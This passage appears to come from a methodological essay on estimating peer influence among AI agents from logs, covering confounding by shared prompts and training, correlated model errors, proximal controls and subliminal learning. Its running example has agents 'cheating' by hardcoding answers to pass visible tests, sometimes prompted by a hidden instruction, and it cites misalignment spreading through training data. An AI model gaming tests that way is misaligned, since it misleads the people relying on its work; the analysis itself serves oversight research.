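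The theorem for networks assumes that the chosen summary captures everything about the peers' behaviour that matters to the focal agent. Hao and colleagues' data show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A straight line through these figures gives about 30 points per correct peer, but the first adds 8 and the second 47. The summary "at least one peer was correct" is worse, because it combines cases with accuracies as different as 14.0% and 89.2%. Its effect would be about 8 points in logs where one peer is usually correct and about 84 points where three usually are, even if the agent responds to its peers the same way in both.

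Representing a message only as a number can also omit its wording, which may affect how other agents respond. Dhayalkar used the measured updates to simulate populations of 10,000 agents that passed estimates to one another. The populations started from the same estimates and had the same connections, but with the Qwen2.5-3B updates, average confidence ended at 0.30 when the messages sounded certain and at 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

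*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) separates using a summary to define an effect from assuming that the summary captures all the causal information. Even if that assumption is wrong, the summary can still define a meaningful effect, which is the average difference in expected outcomes between two of its values. In experiments, standard estimators converge to that difference under mild conditions.

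Defining A as "any peer cheated" causes more problems in logs than in a randomized experiment, because nobody randomized which peers cheated. A hidden instruction might make three peers cheat where only one would have otherwise, and A is true in both cases. The negative controls may then fail too. If Z comes from the peers' other behaviour, it may predict how many of them cheated even after U is fixed. That number affects Y and A does not record it, so Z would still be associated with Y once A and U are fixed, which violates an assumption of the method.

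A more detailed summary reduces this risk but needs more data. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) notes that an estimator can remain unbiased when the summary is finer than necessary, although its variance increases. Another option is to report a range. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) develops bounds for this purpose but assumes the analyst knows the whole network, which would not be true if agents had a hidden message board.

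Comparisons between extremes can also be hard to estimate. Suppose that in one shared context each of ten peers cheats independently 30% of the time. All ten will cheat in about 6 runs per million, so an estimate of "all cheat" against "none cheat" would rest almost entirely on extrapolation. Karwa and colleagues prove that even in standard randomized experiments, the sample needed for fixed comparisons like this can grow exponentially with the number of peers. Estimating effects averaged over a realistic mix of peer behaviour can require a much smaller sample. For most logs, it is probably better to estimate the effect of one more peer cheating.

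### What has to happen first

The peer's behaviour has to come before the outcome. If the analyst uses the focal agent's earlier behaviour as W, that behaviour and A must also not influence each other. When both come from the same time step, the agents must not affect each other during that step. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen find this plausible for students' grades in a single semester, but less credible for the number of political tweets over a year, because people respond to one another's tweets within the year. Statisticians call this the temporal aggregation problem.

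Two agents that take turns replying every 30 seconds produce 960 messages in an eight-hour session, and a session total does not show the order in which they were sent.

In the linear example, where the true effect is 0.3, influence between the agents within the same day lowers the estimate. Let A be the peer's total on Monday, W the focal agent's total on Monday, and Y the focal agent's total on Tuesday. If the peer also influences the focal agent during Monday, so that W = U + 0.2A + noise, the method returns 0.1 because it subtracts Monday's influence as if it were bias from the shared context. If the focal agent influences the peer on Monday instead, so that A = U + 0.2W + noise, the method returns 0.05. In both cases the analyst would conclude that the peer has little effect.

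Message-level timestamps can restore the order. The analyst chooses an event that happens in every run, such as the peer's first submission after a failed test, and defines A as whether that submission used the shortcut. W is measured from what the focal agent did before the submission, and Y from the first file the focal agent starts after the submission becomes readable. The peer's first shortcut would be a poor choice of event because some runs have none.

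The analyst should also avoid starting the measurement period for Y when the focal agent opens the peer's work, because the shared context may determine whether the agent opens it. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' shared-store experiment, the common prompt determined this.

The team experiment by Ozer and colleagues was designed with a suitable order of events. Agents took turns with one action each, and the scripted teammate posted only after every agent had run its tests once, so nothing an agent did before the post could be a response to it. Ordinary logs can approximate this order if they record when each message became available, but only for the channels the analyst knows about.

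### A shared file is both a cause and a channel

Before the peer writes to a shared memory or file, that memory or file is a common cause of both agents' behavior, because both read the same text. Afterwards, it is also a way for the peer to influence the focal agent. Adjusting for its final contents would therefore remove part of the peer effect along with the confounding.

In the linear example, let U be the context before the peer acts, and suppose that the peer's action shifts it to U + 0.2A. The focal agent responds to the changed context, so

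Y = 0.3A + (U + 0.2A) + noise = 0.5A + U + noise.

The total effect is now 0.5, of which 0.3 is direct and 0.2 runs through the file. The estimate depends on when the analyst records W:

| | W recorded before the peer acts | W recorded after the peer acts |
|---|---|---|
| W | U + noise | U + 0.2A + noise |
| Matching covariances with A | 2a + w = 2 | 2a + 1.4w = 2 |
| Matching covariances with Z | a + w = 1.5 | a + 1.2w = 1.5 |
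| Estimated effect, a | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The peer effect is 0.5, because a peer that behaved differently would also have left a different file. The direct effect, 0.3, is what would remain if someone undid the peer's changes to the file, which may interest an operator considering making the memory read-only. A late W gives the direct effect only because the peer's edit shifts W and Y equally in this example. If the edit shifted W by 0.1A, the same calculation would give 0.4, which is neither the total nor the direct effect.

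A version history shows when the peer first changed the file, and therefore which of the focal agent's actions came before that change. Memory that persists between runs complicates this ordering, because what the peer writes in one run becomes part of the shared context in the next. The runs are then no longer separate episodes.

### Questions that an average cannot answer

An average peer effect does not establish who caused a particular incident. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 2,436 of 5,200 answers changed when agents saw their peers' answers, and 1,923 changed when they did not. From these totals alone, peers could have caused anywhere from 21% to all of the 2,436 changes. Hao and colleagues tested each agent in both conditions and found that 1,342 of the 2,436 answers also changed without peers. Even this comparison does not establish what caused an individual change, because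 GPT-4o sometimes gives different answers to identical prompts. The log of a real incident contains only one of the two conditions, so it does not allow the comparison at all.

The average also does not show how the influence travels. The total effect would still be 0.5 if all of it ran through the file. Tracing the path takes other experiments. For example, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that an answer changed by a peer's message can already be recoverable before the receiving agent has written any reasoning. An analyst who has only finished logs cannot stop an agent partway to check this.

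Removing an agent differs from changing its behaviour. A peer that doesn't cheat still does its share of the work and posts messages. If an operator removes it, other agents take over its tasks, read different files and respond to one another's changes, possibly for many rounds. Effects measured over one step may not add up to the final result. Dhayalkar found that a simple averaging rule predicted single updates reasonably well but could wrongly predict the group's final conclusion. When 12 copies of Qwen2.5-3B discussed a false claim, their confidence in it fell, while the rule predicted a rise. To learn what happens without an agent, an operator would have to run the system without it.

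## Working out what the agents share

After defining A and Y, the analyst lists everything that could affect both agents' behaviour. This usually includes the system prompt, the tools, retrieved documents, the task, and the base model and its training. The analyst then checks whether each factor varies across the observations, because a factor that is identical in every run cannot cause a correlation between the two agents' behaviour.

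### Constant and varying context

In the invented deployment from earlier, a hidden line in half of 1,000 runs produced a naive estimate of about 50 points, although neither agent affected the other. If the line is in all 1,000 runs instead, each agent cheats 80% of the time. Both agents are then expected to cheat in 640 runs, only the peer in 160, only the focal agent in 160, and neither in 40. The focal agent cheats in 80% of runs whether or not the peer cheats, so the naive estimate is zero, which is correct. The line causes most of the cheating, but it does not confound the comparison because it is present in every run.

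This estimate applies only to runs that contain the line. If the analyst adds logs from a deployment without it, the line varies again and the bias returns. So whether something confounds the estimate depends partly on which runs the analyst pools. Logs from one operator over one week probably contain fewer hidden differences than logs from fifty operators over a year.

Ezaki and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since GPT-6 Sol's unusual agreement came from an identifier that varied between groups, not from the identical prompt. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found something similar within single small models. Ali put the same set of questions to a model 30 to 100 times and checked whether answers to different questions tended to be right or wrong on the same passes. Ali detected no such tendency in 12 tests with independently drawn answers,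 but it appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes the sampler's random draws) or a set of worked examples that changed from pass to pass. Llama-3-8B, for instance, copied the answer letters in its examples. The test could have missed a pattern confined to a few questions.

A constant instruction can still matter if its effect depends on something that varies. For the line about visible tests, the varying factor is whether a test fails, and the line determines how strong the effect of a failure is.

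### Going through the list

| Shared item | How it can vary between runs | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator edits it, or software inserts a date, name or identifier | Many agents changing their behaviour at the same moment |
| Tools | New versions, outages, rate limits | Error messages and response times |
| Retrieved documents | Results depend on the query and on the state of the index | The same phrases, links or file names in both agents' output |
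| Task inputs | They nearly always differ | Task descriptions, files and tests |
| Base model and training | The operator switches models, or one model responds differently to different tasks | Model names, and repeats of the same task |
| Sampling settings | Seeds and temperature change | Usually nothing |

The analyst can adjust for anything the logs record, and whatever else varies belongs to U. Even a coarse record helps. Comparing only runs from the same operator in the same week removes confounding from every shared factor that stayed constant during that week, whether or not anyone knows what it was. This leaves fewer comparisons, and a prompt that changed midweek still confounds them. If the peer can edit shared memory, only the memory's state before the peer acts counts as context.

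The studies below are about models. None of them varied a shared tool or a retrieved document, so they don't measure how much either one makes agents agree.

### Why shared training confounds

The base model can be a source of confounding even if every agent in every run uses the same one, because its response varies from task to task while its weights stay constant. Suppose that, because of its training, a model takes the shortcut 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Two copies working on the same task, or on closely related ones, would produce exactly the table from the hidden-line example without any hidden line. Here U is what the model tends to do on a given task.

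This happens only if the agents' tasks are related. If the operator assigned the two tasks independently at random, the model's tendency on one would carry no information about its tendency on the other, but operators rarely assign tasks that way within a project.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how closely copies of a model agree when they cannot influence each other. They ran four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters separately on questions with one true and one false answer. Errors from two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, compared with 0.396 for runs of different models. By a standard statistical formula, N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, so ten copies at 0.679 are equivalent to about 1.4.

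Begin and colleagues also let agents trade in a simulated prediction market, where each could see a price that the others' bets had moved. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B had an error correlation of 0.655 in the market and 0.588 in the separate runs. The two set-ups differ too much for the gap between these figures to measure influence, but most of the correlation was present when the agents could not influence one another.

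Part of the correlation comes from preference optimization, a training step that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In the Tulu 3 models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

Those tests used question answering, whereas *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 missions in which one agent hands over to another. Some pairs used the same model and others used different models. When both agents were instances of one Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where either failed. Failures were less strongly associated when the two models differed, and choosing the second model from another vendor made no significant further difference. The 90% may reflect influence as well as shared training, because the first agent passes something to the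 second during a handoff.

Mixing models removes only some of the shared context. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

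In the data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Models listed under different vendors in a log may therefore be effectively the same model.

Newer models still tend to make errors together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.528 within model families and 0.459 across them in a pool of 15 models. In a larger pool of 67, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better. Their errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between different Gemini models, but at only 0.07 between leading and open-weight models. *Do Large Language Models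 Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What counts as too much agreement

A high correlation is not always good evidence of shared training. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The average was still 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three act as a single oracle with noise.

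Much of this correlation arises because an error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each question would have errors that correlate at 0.75, because the shared outcome has variance 0.25 and each forecast adds only 1/12. The models do far better than random numbers, but well-calibrated forecasters about as accurate as the models would still show a correlation of about 0.7 if their forecasts were independent once the outcome was fixed. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models share beliefs, though they may well do so.

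Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more broadly that agreement is "too much" only relative to a baseline the analyst chooses. They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for differences in question difficulty as well as model ability. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

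However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so if every model in the data fails a question for the same reason, the analysis classes the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured difficulty independently of the models, by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. On 1,000 items, nine models from seven families gave the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than Kohli's simulation predicted for nine independent voters, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with finer difficulty categories. The items that people disagree about are evidently not the same ones that models get wrong. This suggests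 that adjusting for people's ratings of task difficulty would remove only a little of the shared context.

A task that is hard for every model and a misconception learned in training can both confound an estimate of a peer effect, and U includes both, so it matters little here whether the agreement is called monoculture. More importantly, Jo and colleagues prove in the same paper that for any pattern of yes-or-no behaviour among m agents, some hidden variable with at most 2^m values would make the agents independent once that variable is fixed.

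The theorem also applies when influence produced the agreement. In the invented deployment with real imitation, four hidden contexts would reproduce the logs if each determined what both agents do and they occurred in 32.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 42.5% of runs. Overlap requires the peer's behaviour to vary within each context, so it rules out this extreme explanation but not milder ones such as the hidden line.

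### A factor that neither control reflects

The inventory usually turns up more than one hidden factor. Suppose W and Z come from the agents' documentation habits and reflect a general carelessness, U. A flaky test runner, V, also pushes both agents towards shortcuts but has no effect on documentation. In the linear example, with V independent of U and of variance 1, this gives

A = U + V + noise

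Y = 0.3A + U + 0.4V + noise

The variance of A is now 3 and its covariance with Y is 2.3, so the naive slope is 0.77. The two controls give the equations 3a + w = 2.3 and a + w = 1.3, whose solution is a = 0.5 and w = 0.8. The controls remove the bias from U but not the bias from V, so the estimate is 0.5 when the true effect is 0.3. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the remaining bias.

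*Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding bias for linear models in which A is yes or no. In its formula, as in this example, the remaining bias does not depend on how strongly U affects Y. The corrected estimate can also be worse than the naive one when U and V push the outcome in opposite directions. If V's coefficient in Y were −1 instead of 0.4, the biases from U and V would cancel in the naive slope, which would be 0.3, while the corrected estimate would be −0.2.

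Adding a second pair of controls that reflects V solves the problem. With W₂ = V + noise and Z₂ = V + noise, the equations again give 0.3. Cobzaru and colleagues show more generally that the bias disappears in a linear model when there are as many controls of each kind as hidden factors, provided the controls do not all reflect the same combination of factors. The analyst cannot determine the number of factors from the inventory, but can use it to identify candidates and check whether any control would respond to each one.

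A factor that affects only the controls also biases the estimate. Suppose a documentation template, again with variance 1, raises both W and Z but is unrelated to shortcuts. The estimate in the original example is then 0.63, which is still better than the naive 0.8. If the operator instead tells one agent to write the documentation so that the other doesn't have to, the factor raises W and lowers Z, and the estimate is 1.3, much worse than the naive one. Cobzaru and colleagues prove that in their linear model the correction always improves on the naive estimate when the factor moves both controls in the same direction, and they tentatively advise choosing positively associated controls.

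### Copies that behave too much alike

Agreement between copies also threatens overlap. In the linear example, the peer's behaviour varies within a fixed context only because of the noise in A. If this noise has variance s² instead of 1, the equations become

(1 + s²)a + w = 0.3(1 + s²) + 1

a + w = 1.3

Subtracting one from the other leaves s²a = 0.3s², so a = 0.3 for any positive s². But as s² gets smaller, the estimate depends more on a tiny difference between two noisy quantities.

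The size of the problem follows from the quantity A − Z, which is unrelated to W and so isolates the effect of A. It has variance 1 + s² and covariance s² with A. The remainder, which is the noise in Y minus the noise in W, has variance 2. In a large sample of n independent observations, the variance of the estimate is therefore approximately 2(1 + s²)/(s⁴n). Two copies doing the same task would have behaviour that correlates at 1/(1 + s²), so the requirement can also be read from how alike the copies are:

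| s² | Correlation between copies | Observations for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 2 million |
| 0 | 1 | no number is enough |

The naive estimate can look precise even when it is far from the true effect. At s² = 0.1 with 22,000 observations, it would be 1.21, about four times the true effect, with a standard error below 0.01.

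The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, can greatly change these requirements. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, the error correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the linear example, those correlations would require about 7,000 and 500 observations. The conversion is rough because the data are right-or-wrong answers, not the kind of scores the example assumes. Still, an operator who lowers the temperature to make agents more predictable also makes their influence on one another harder to measure.

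A higher temperature creates overlap only on tasks where the model gives some real probability to both cheating and not cheating. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes an analogous limit on randomness. It distinguishes errors due to a learning algorithm's own randomness from errors due to the training sample. If the sample contains no example of some rare kind of case, every model trained on it may fail on that case, and rerunning the algorithm on the same sample does not help much.

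With deterministic copies on identical inputs, s² is zero. Both equations become a + w = 1.3, so any split of 1.3 between a and w fits. Relevance fails too, because the peer's behaviour already reveals the shared context and Z can add no information about W. If the behaviour is yes-or-no, the focal agent matches the peer in every logged run, whether it imitates the peer completely or is not influenced at all.

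Repeating a task under the same recorded configuration allows a partial check. If the peer does the same thing in every one of many repeats, that task offers little or no overlap. Variation between repeats is less conclusive, because an unrecorded part of the context may have changed. The analyst can drop the tasks on which the peer never varied and report an effect for the rest, or use runs in which the peer and the focal agent have different base models. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.396 between different models, which would correspond to about 220 observations in the linear example, compared with about 1,300 for copies of the same model.

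## Choosing the two controls without seeing inside the agents

An analyst can tell from logs whether two candidate controls vary together, but not why. The case for a particular W and Z therefore depends mostly on what the analyst knows about the deployment: what each agent could read and when, and what job the operator gave it. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe two ways to find controls in network data, and both carry over to agents, though not perfectly.

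### Auxiliary variables and earlier behaviour

One strategy, which the earlier headache example follows, uses an auxiliary variable, C, which every unit has, which does not affect other units, and which does not influence who is connected to whom. The focal unit's own C becomes W, and the C of other units becomes Z. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that this choice meets all three independence conditions if the following hold once the shared context is fixed:

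- The focal unit's C is unrelated to every other unit's C and earlier behaviour.
- The focal unit's later behaviour is unrelated to other units' C, among cases with the same A.

Skipped documentation in the invented deployment is an auxiliary variable of this kind. The conditions restrict only the links between agents, so a peer that skips documentation may also be more likely to cheat for reasons specific to that peer. In one of the published diagrams, Z comes after A and depends on it, which is not a problem because the method compares cases with the same A.

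The other strategy takes both controls from the behaviour under study, measured at baseline. W is the focal unit's baseline behaviour, and Z is that of units at least two steps away, such as peers of peers. Units must not affect one another's behaviour within the baseline period, and the distant units must not affect the focal unit's outcome except through A. The analyst needs no extra data, and W is on the same scale as Y, which makes a bridge function more likely to exist. The analyst can also mix the strategies, using baseline behaviour as W and an auxiliary variable as Z.

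For agents, baseline behaviour could be whether the focal agent had already taken a shortcut before the peer's first submission. The timestamps make this order easier to establish than it is for students. But if the peer could read the focal agent's earlier work, the peer may have copied the shortcut, and then W affects A. Restricting W to what the focal agent did before anyone could read its work avoids this problem, but leaves little behaviour to measure, and that behaviour may come before any test has failed. If the hidden instruction has no effect until a test fails, W then contains no information about the instruction.

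When agents work in a chain, each passing its accepted submissions to the next, a peer's peer (the agent two steps back) could supply Z. This works only if A records everything relevant that reaches the focal agent. If the peer builds on a file that the earlier agent wrote, the focal agent reads that agent's code directly, even though the two never exchanged a message. A team whose agents all read a single repository has no peers of peers, because no agent is two steps away from any other.

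### Candidates in agent logs

| Candidate | Role | Condition it must meet | Support from outside | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agent's behaviour before first contact | W | The peer neither influenced it nor reacted to it | Timestamps, including when each output became readable | Memory from an earlier run carries influence over, or the hidden instruction has no effect yet |
| Answers to off-topic questions | W from the focal agent, Z from the peer | The peer's behaviour does not change W, and Z does not reach the focal agent | The analyst asks before contact, on copies of the agents | Conversation or extra work shifts late answers, and early answers may not reflect the context |
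| Formatting habits | W or Z | Style does not spread between the agents | Early outputs, or files the other agent cannot read | Agents imitate each other's style, or an automatic formatter removes the differences |
| Tool-error rates | W or Z | One agent's work does not cause the other's errors | Separate servers and usage quotas | The agents compete for one server or quota |
| Behaviour of the peer's own peer | Z | It reaches the focal agent only through A | Records of which agent read what | The peer passes on more than A records |
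| Output of an agent with no channel to the pair | W or Z | It has the same hidden context and no route to or from the pair | Separate projects, access records | An unlogged channel, or a different prompt |

Tool errors can fail as controls even though no agent chooses them. If W is the number of timeouts the focal agent sees, a peer that hardcodes an answer lowers W, because it stops rerunning the tests and frees the test server. The peer's own errors can also fail as Z if its repeated retries use up a shared quota and the focal agent takes a shortcut because it can no longer run anything.

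Agents with no channel to the pair resemble a control that statisticians already use. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* describes a 2026 method in which units that never received a treatment serve as proxies for the hidden factor behind both treatment and outcome. For AI agents, the untreated units could be agents on other projects in the same deployment, and two of them could serve as the two controls. If one skipped documentation at the rates assumed earlier for W and the other at the rates assumed for Z, the calculation would give the same result, because it depends only on how each control relates to the hidden line. However, agents on other projects share the operator's prompt but not the pair's task, so if the model tends to cheat on that task, neither control reflects the tendency and that part of the bias remains.

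W also must not come after the outcome. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), which constructs controls for gene-editing experiments, rules out any arrow from Y to W, because the treatment could then affect W through the outcome. Documentation that the focal agent writes after deciding whether to cheat is therefore a poor W, even if the peer never influences it directly.

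An analyst with several plausible candidates can use more than a single pair. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out that the auxiliary variables of all other units can serve together as Z, which may make the estimate more precise. Some candidates will probably be invalid, and *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Off-topic answers after thirty rounds of conversation

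Off-topic behaviour is the most tempting source of W. If two agents are writing code, a peer's shortcut should not affect how the focal agent answers a personality questionnaire, but a hidden prompt might well affect both. Zheng and colleagues' experiment on identical copies is the closest available test of this idea.

The copies, all of one Qwen3 model, had to divide a budget among five uses. The budget was a community grant in one scenario (Greenfield) and a company's AI spending in the other (Riverton). Half the copies had one brief and half had another, and each talked only with copies in its own half. As described earlier, 30 rounds of talk shifted their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire by about 0.9 points in both scenarios, compared with copies that never talked. All eight Greenfield groups that talked changed more than any of the five that did not. Interaction can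 therefore change behaviour even on a topic unrelated to the conversation.

Copies that wrote alone showed about three-quarters of this shift, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant in either scenario (p = 0.14 and 0.39). This is weak evidence that partners had no effect, because the comparison used eight groups against five and the 95% intervals extend to 0.48 and 0.51, more than half of the whole shift.

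None of this directly tests whether off-topic answers can serve as W, because Zheng and colleagues varied whether the agents talked, and the condition on W concerns what the peer did. Suppose every run contains 30 rounds of conversation, which shift the focal agent's answers by the same amount, c, in every run. In the linear example, W becomes U + c + noise. Adding a constant changes no covariance, so the estimate is still the correct 0.3. If the shift instead depends on the peer's behaviour, as in the earlier example of influence within a day, where W = U + 0.2A + noise, the estimate falls to 0.1.

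Such dependence seems plausible, because the average answers moved in different directions in the two scenarios. Extraversion and neuroticism rose by 0.30 and 0.36 points in Greenfield, while agreeableness and openness fell by 0.26 and 0.36 points in Riverton. This suggests that the subject matter affected the answers, with or without a partner. A peer that takes shortcuts will give the focal agent different things to read and write about than one that reports a broken test.

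The solo result is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because if writing more is enough to shift the answers, a peer can change W by changing how much work the focal agent has. A peer that hardcodes a test may finish early without any discussion, while one that reports the problem may start a long exchange. Pooling runs with and without contact makes this worse if the analyst codes a silent peer as A = 0, since A then partly records whether a conversation took place.

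The size of the shift also depends on the model. In GPT-4.1-mini, talking added 0.112 and 0.003 points in the two scenarios, compared with 1.645 and 1.289 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An analyst who finds that one model's answers are stable can therefore infer little about whether another's are.

Answers from before first contact avoid all of these problems. An analyst who can question the agents should do so then, without changing their memory, as the probes in this experiment did. It is unclear whether early answers reflect the shared context well enough to be useful. The personality results only measure changes over time, so they do not show whether copies with different briefs answered differently at the start. The answers are also noisy. At a temperature of 0.7, the answers of copies that did nothing between the two questionnaires still changed by 0.76 and 0.71 points in total, although at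 temperature zero they were the same both times. Independent noise does not bias the method, but it increases the number of runs needed.

An analyst who has only logs cannot question the agents, so must rely on incidental habits, such as the layout of commit messages. These habits are also safer to record early. Zheng and colleagues measured how much more the wording of agents' stated beliefs overlapped within a half than across halves. Between rounds 5 and 30, this gap grew from 0.059 to 0.087 in Greenfield and from 0.040 to 0.067 in Riverton. It stayed flat or shrank among copies that wrote alone. The text was about the budget, so habits that only involve formatting may spread less.

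### When agents train on one another's outputs

A peer can also affect an agent's unrelated behaviour through training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those sequences. The copy then chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call this effect subliminal learning. They also generated numbers with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Models trained on those numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls.

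If an operator retrains the focal agent on the peer's outputs after the peer acts and before the analyst measures W, an off-topic W may no longer be valid, even if its topic is far from cheating. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 colour preferences and found that training on one teacher's outputs also shifted students' answers towards other colours, in a clustered pattern. Retraining can invalidate Z too, because a file the focal agent never had permission to read may end up in its training data.

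Merely reading a peer's output does not appear to cause subliminal learning. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data into a model's prompt instead of training the model on it, its preferences stayed at the baseline. For agents whose weights stay fixed during the period under study, subliminal learning is therefore no reason to reject an off-topic W, though the ordinary effects of conversation still are.

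The evidence on retraining is mixed. Transmission requires the teacher and student to have the same or closely matched base models, as copies in a fleet would. However, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small addition to the weights, and disappears when training updates all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used ordinary paraphrased text instead of numbers and found strong transfer for two of five animal preferences.

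The effect could still matter for commercial agents. Cloud and colleagues obtained their GPT-4.1 results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. The effect also does not require training on a teacher's text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model can pick up a judge's trait when it trains on its own outputs and receives only scores from the judge. Two agents trained with the same judge might therefore share a trait that no one could find by reading their training text. This would be shared context, not influence between the agents, so an off-topic W that picked it up would be working as intended.

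Detecting such a trait may depend on the prompt. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down a chain of ten models, each trained on number sequences from the one before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the next model in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the default system prompt, the tenth model never mentioned owls, although its internal activations still showed the shift. Nief and colleagues found a similar dependence on the prompt. An off-topic question could therefore miss a trait the agents share if it is asked under a different system prompt from the one they work with.

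The simplest protection is to split the logs at every weight update and use only runs in which W, A and Y all fall between two consecutive updates. Whatever the agents learned before that interval is part of the shared context.

### Making controls out of text

Agents produce much more text than structured data, so an analyst may have to construct W and Z from what they write. Chen and colleagues developed a way to do this with medical records. In their example, an irregular heart rhythm may affect both which drug a patient receives and how well the patient recovers. The structured data omit this condition, but clinical notes contain hints of it. One language model reads one note and gives a yes or no answer on whether the patient probably has the condition. A second model does the same with a different note. One answer serves as W and the other as Z, and neither model needs labelled examples.

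All the notes must date from before the treatment. A later note may describe the treatment or its result, so any score derived from it can depend on A and Y. Chen and colleagues exclude hospital discharge summaries for this reason. The equivalent for agents is the summary written at the end of a run, which may well mention the shortcut and what the team did about it.

W and Z must come from separate texts, because any quirk in a shared text would affect both scores and link them for reasons other than the shared context. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, separate texts gave estimates of 1.304 with one scoring model and 1.343 with two. When both scores came from the same text, the estimates were 1.430 and 1.407, and the confidence intervals did not include the true value.

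Two scoring models worked better than one on real clinical notes, although one is enough in theory if the texts are independent given the shared context, and one did slightly better in the simulation. Chen and colleagues knew the diagnoses, so they could measure the odds ratio between the two scores with the diagnosis held fixed, which should be 1. When Flan-T5 XXL produced both scores, the odds ratio was 1.63, 2.07 and 2.35 in three combinations of diagnosis and note type. When OLMo-7B produced one of the scores, it was 1.09, 1.16 and 1.33, and the estimated effects were less biased in all three cases. They suspect that Flan relied on its earlier training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained.

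A second model's errors may still be correlated with the first's. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors, although its sample was too small to rule out chance. Adding more scorers may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

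However, those studies gave every model the same questions. When the scorers read separate texts, a shared weakness links their scores only if the same misleading cue appears in both. For example, the word "urgent" in a task title might lead both scorers to infer a hidden deadline. The analyst can delete such cues before scoring, or record them and adjust for them.

The procedure failed for some combinations of notes. Nursing and radiology notes sometimes both described an illness that the analysis had not measured, such as one patient's lung cancer. For hypertension, the two scores were right only 49% and 52% of the time, worse than always guessing the more common answer. A screening check based on the odds ratio between the two scores detected both problems. The notes and diagnoses in these tests were real, but the treatments and outcomes were simulated.

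Chen and colleagues assume that the text is a record and that nobody acts on it, but agents often write notes so that other agents will act on them. If the peer reads the text used for W before it acts, that text can affect A, and W is no longer valid. W should therefore come from text that the peer could not read, and Z from text that the focal agent could not read.

The other difficulty is that the medical analyst knows which condition to ask about, while an outsider studying the agents does not know about the hidden line on visible tests. The outsider has to guess what to ask, such as whether the writer treats passing the visible tests as the whole goal, and the scores may not reflect any part of the context that the question misses.

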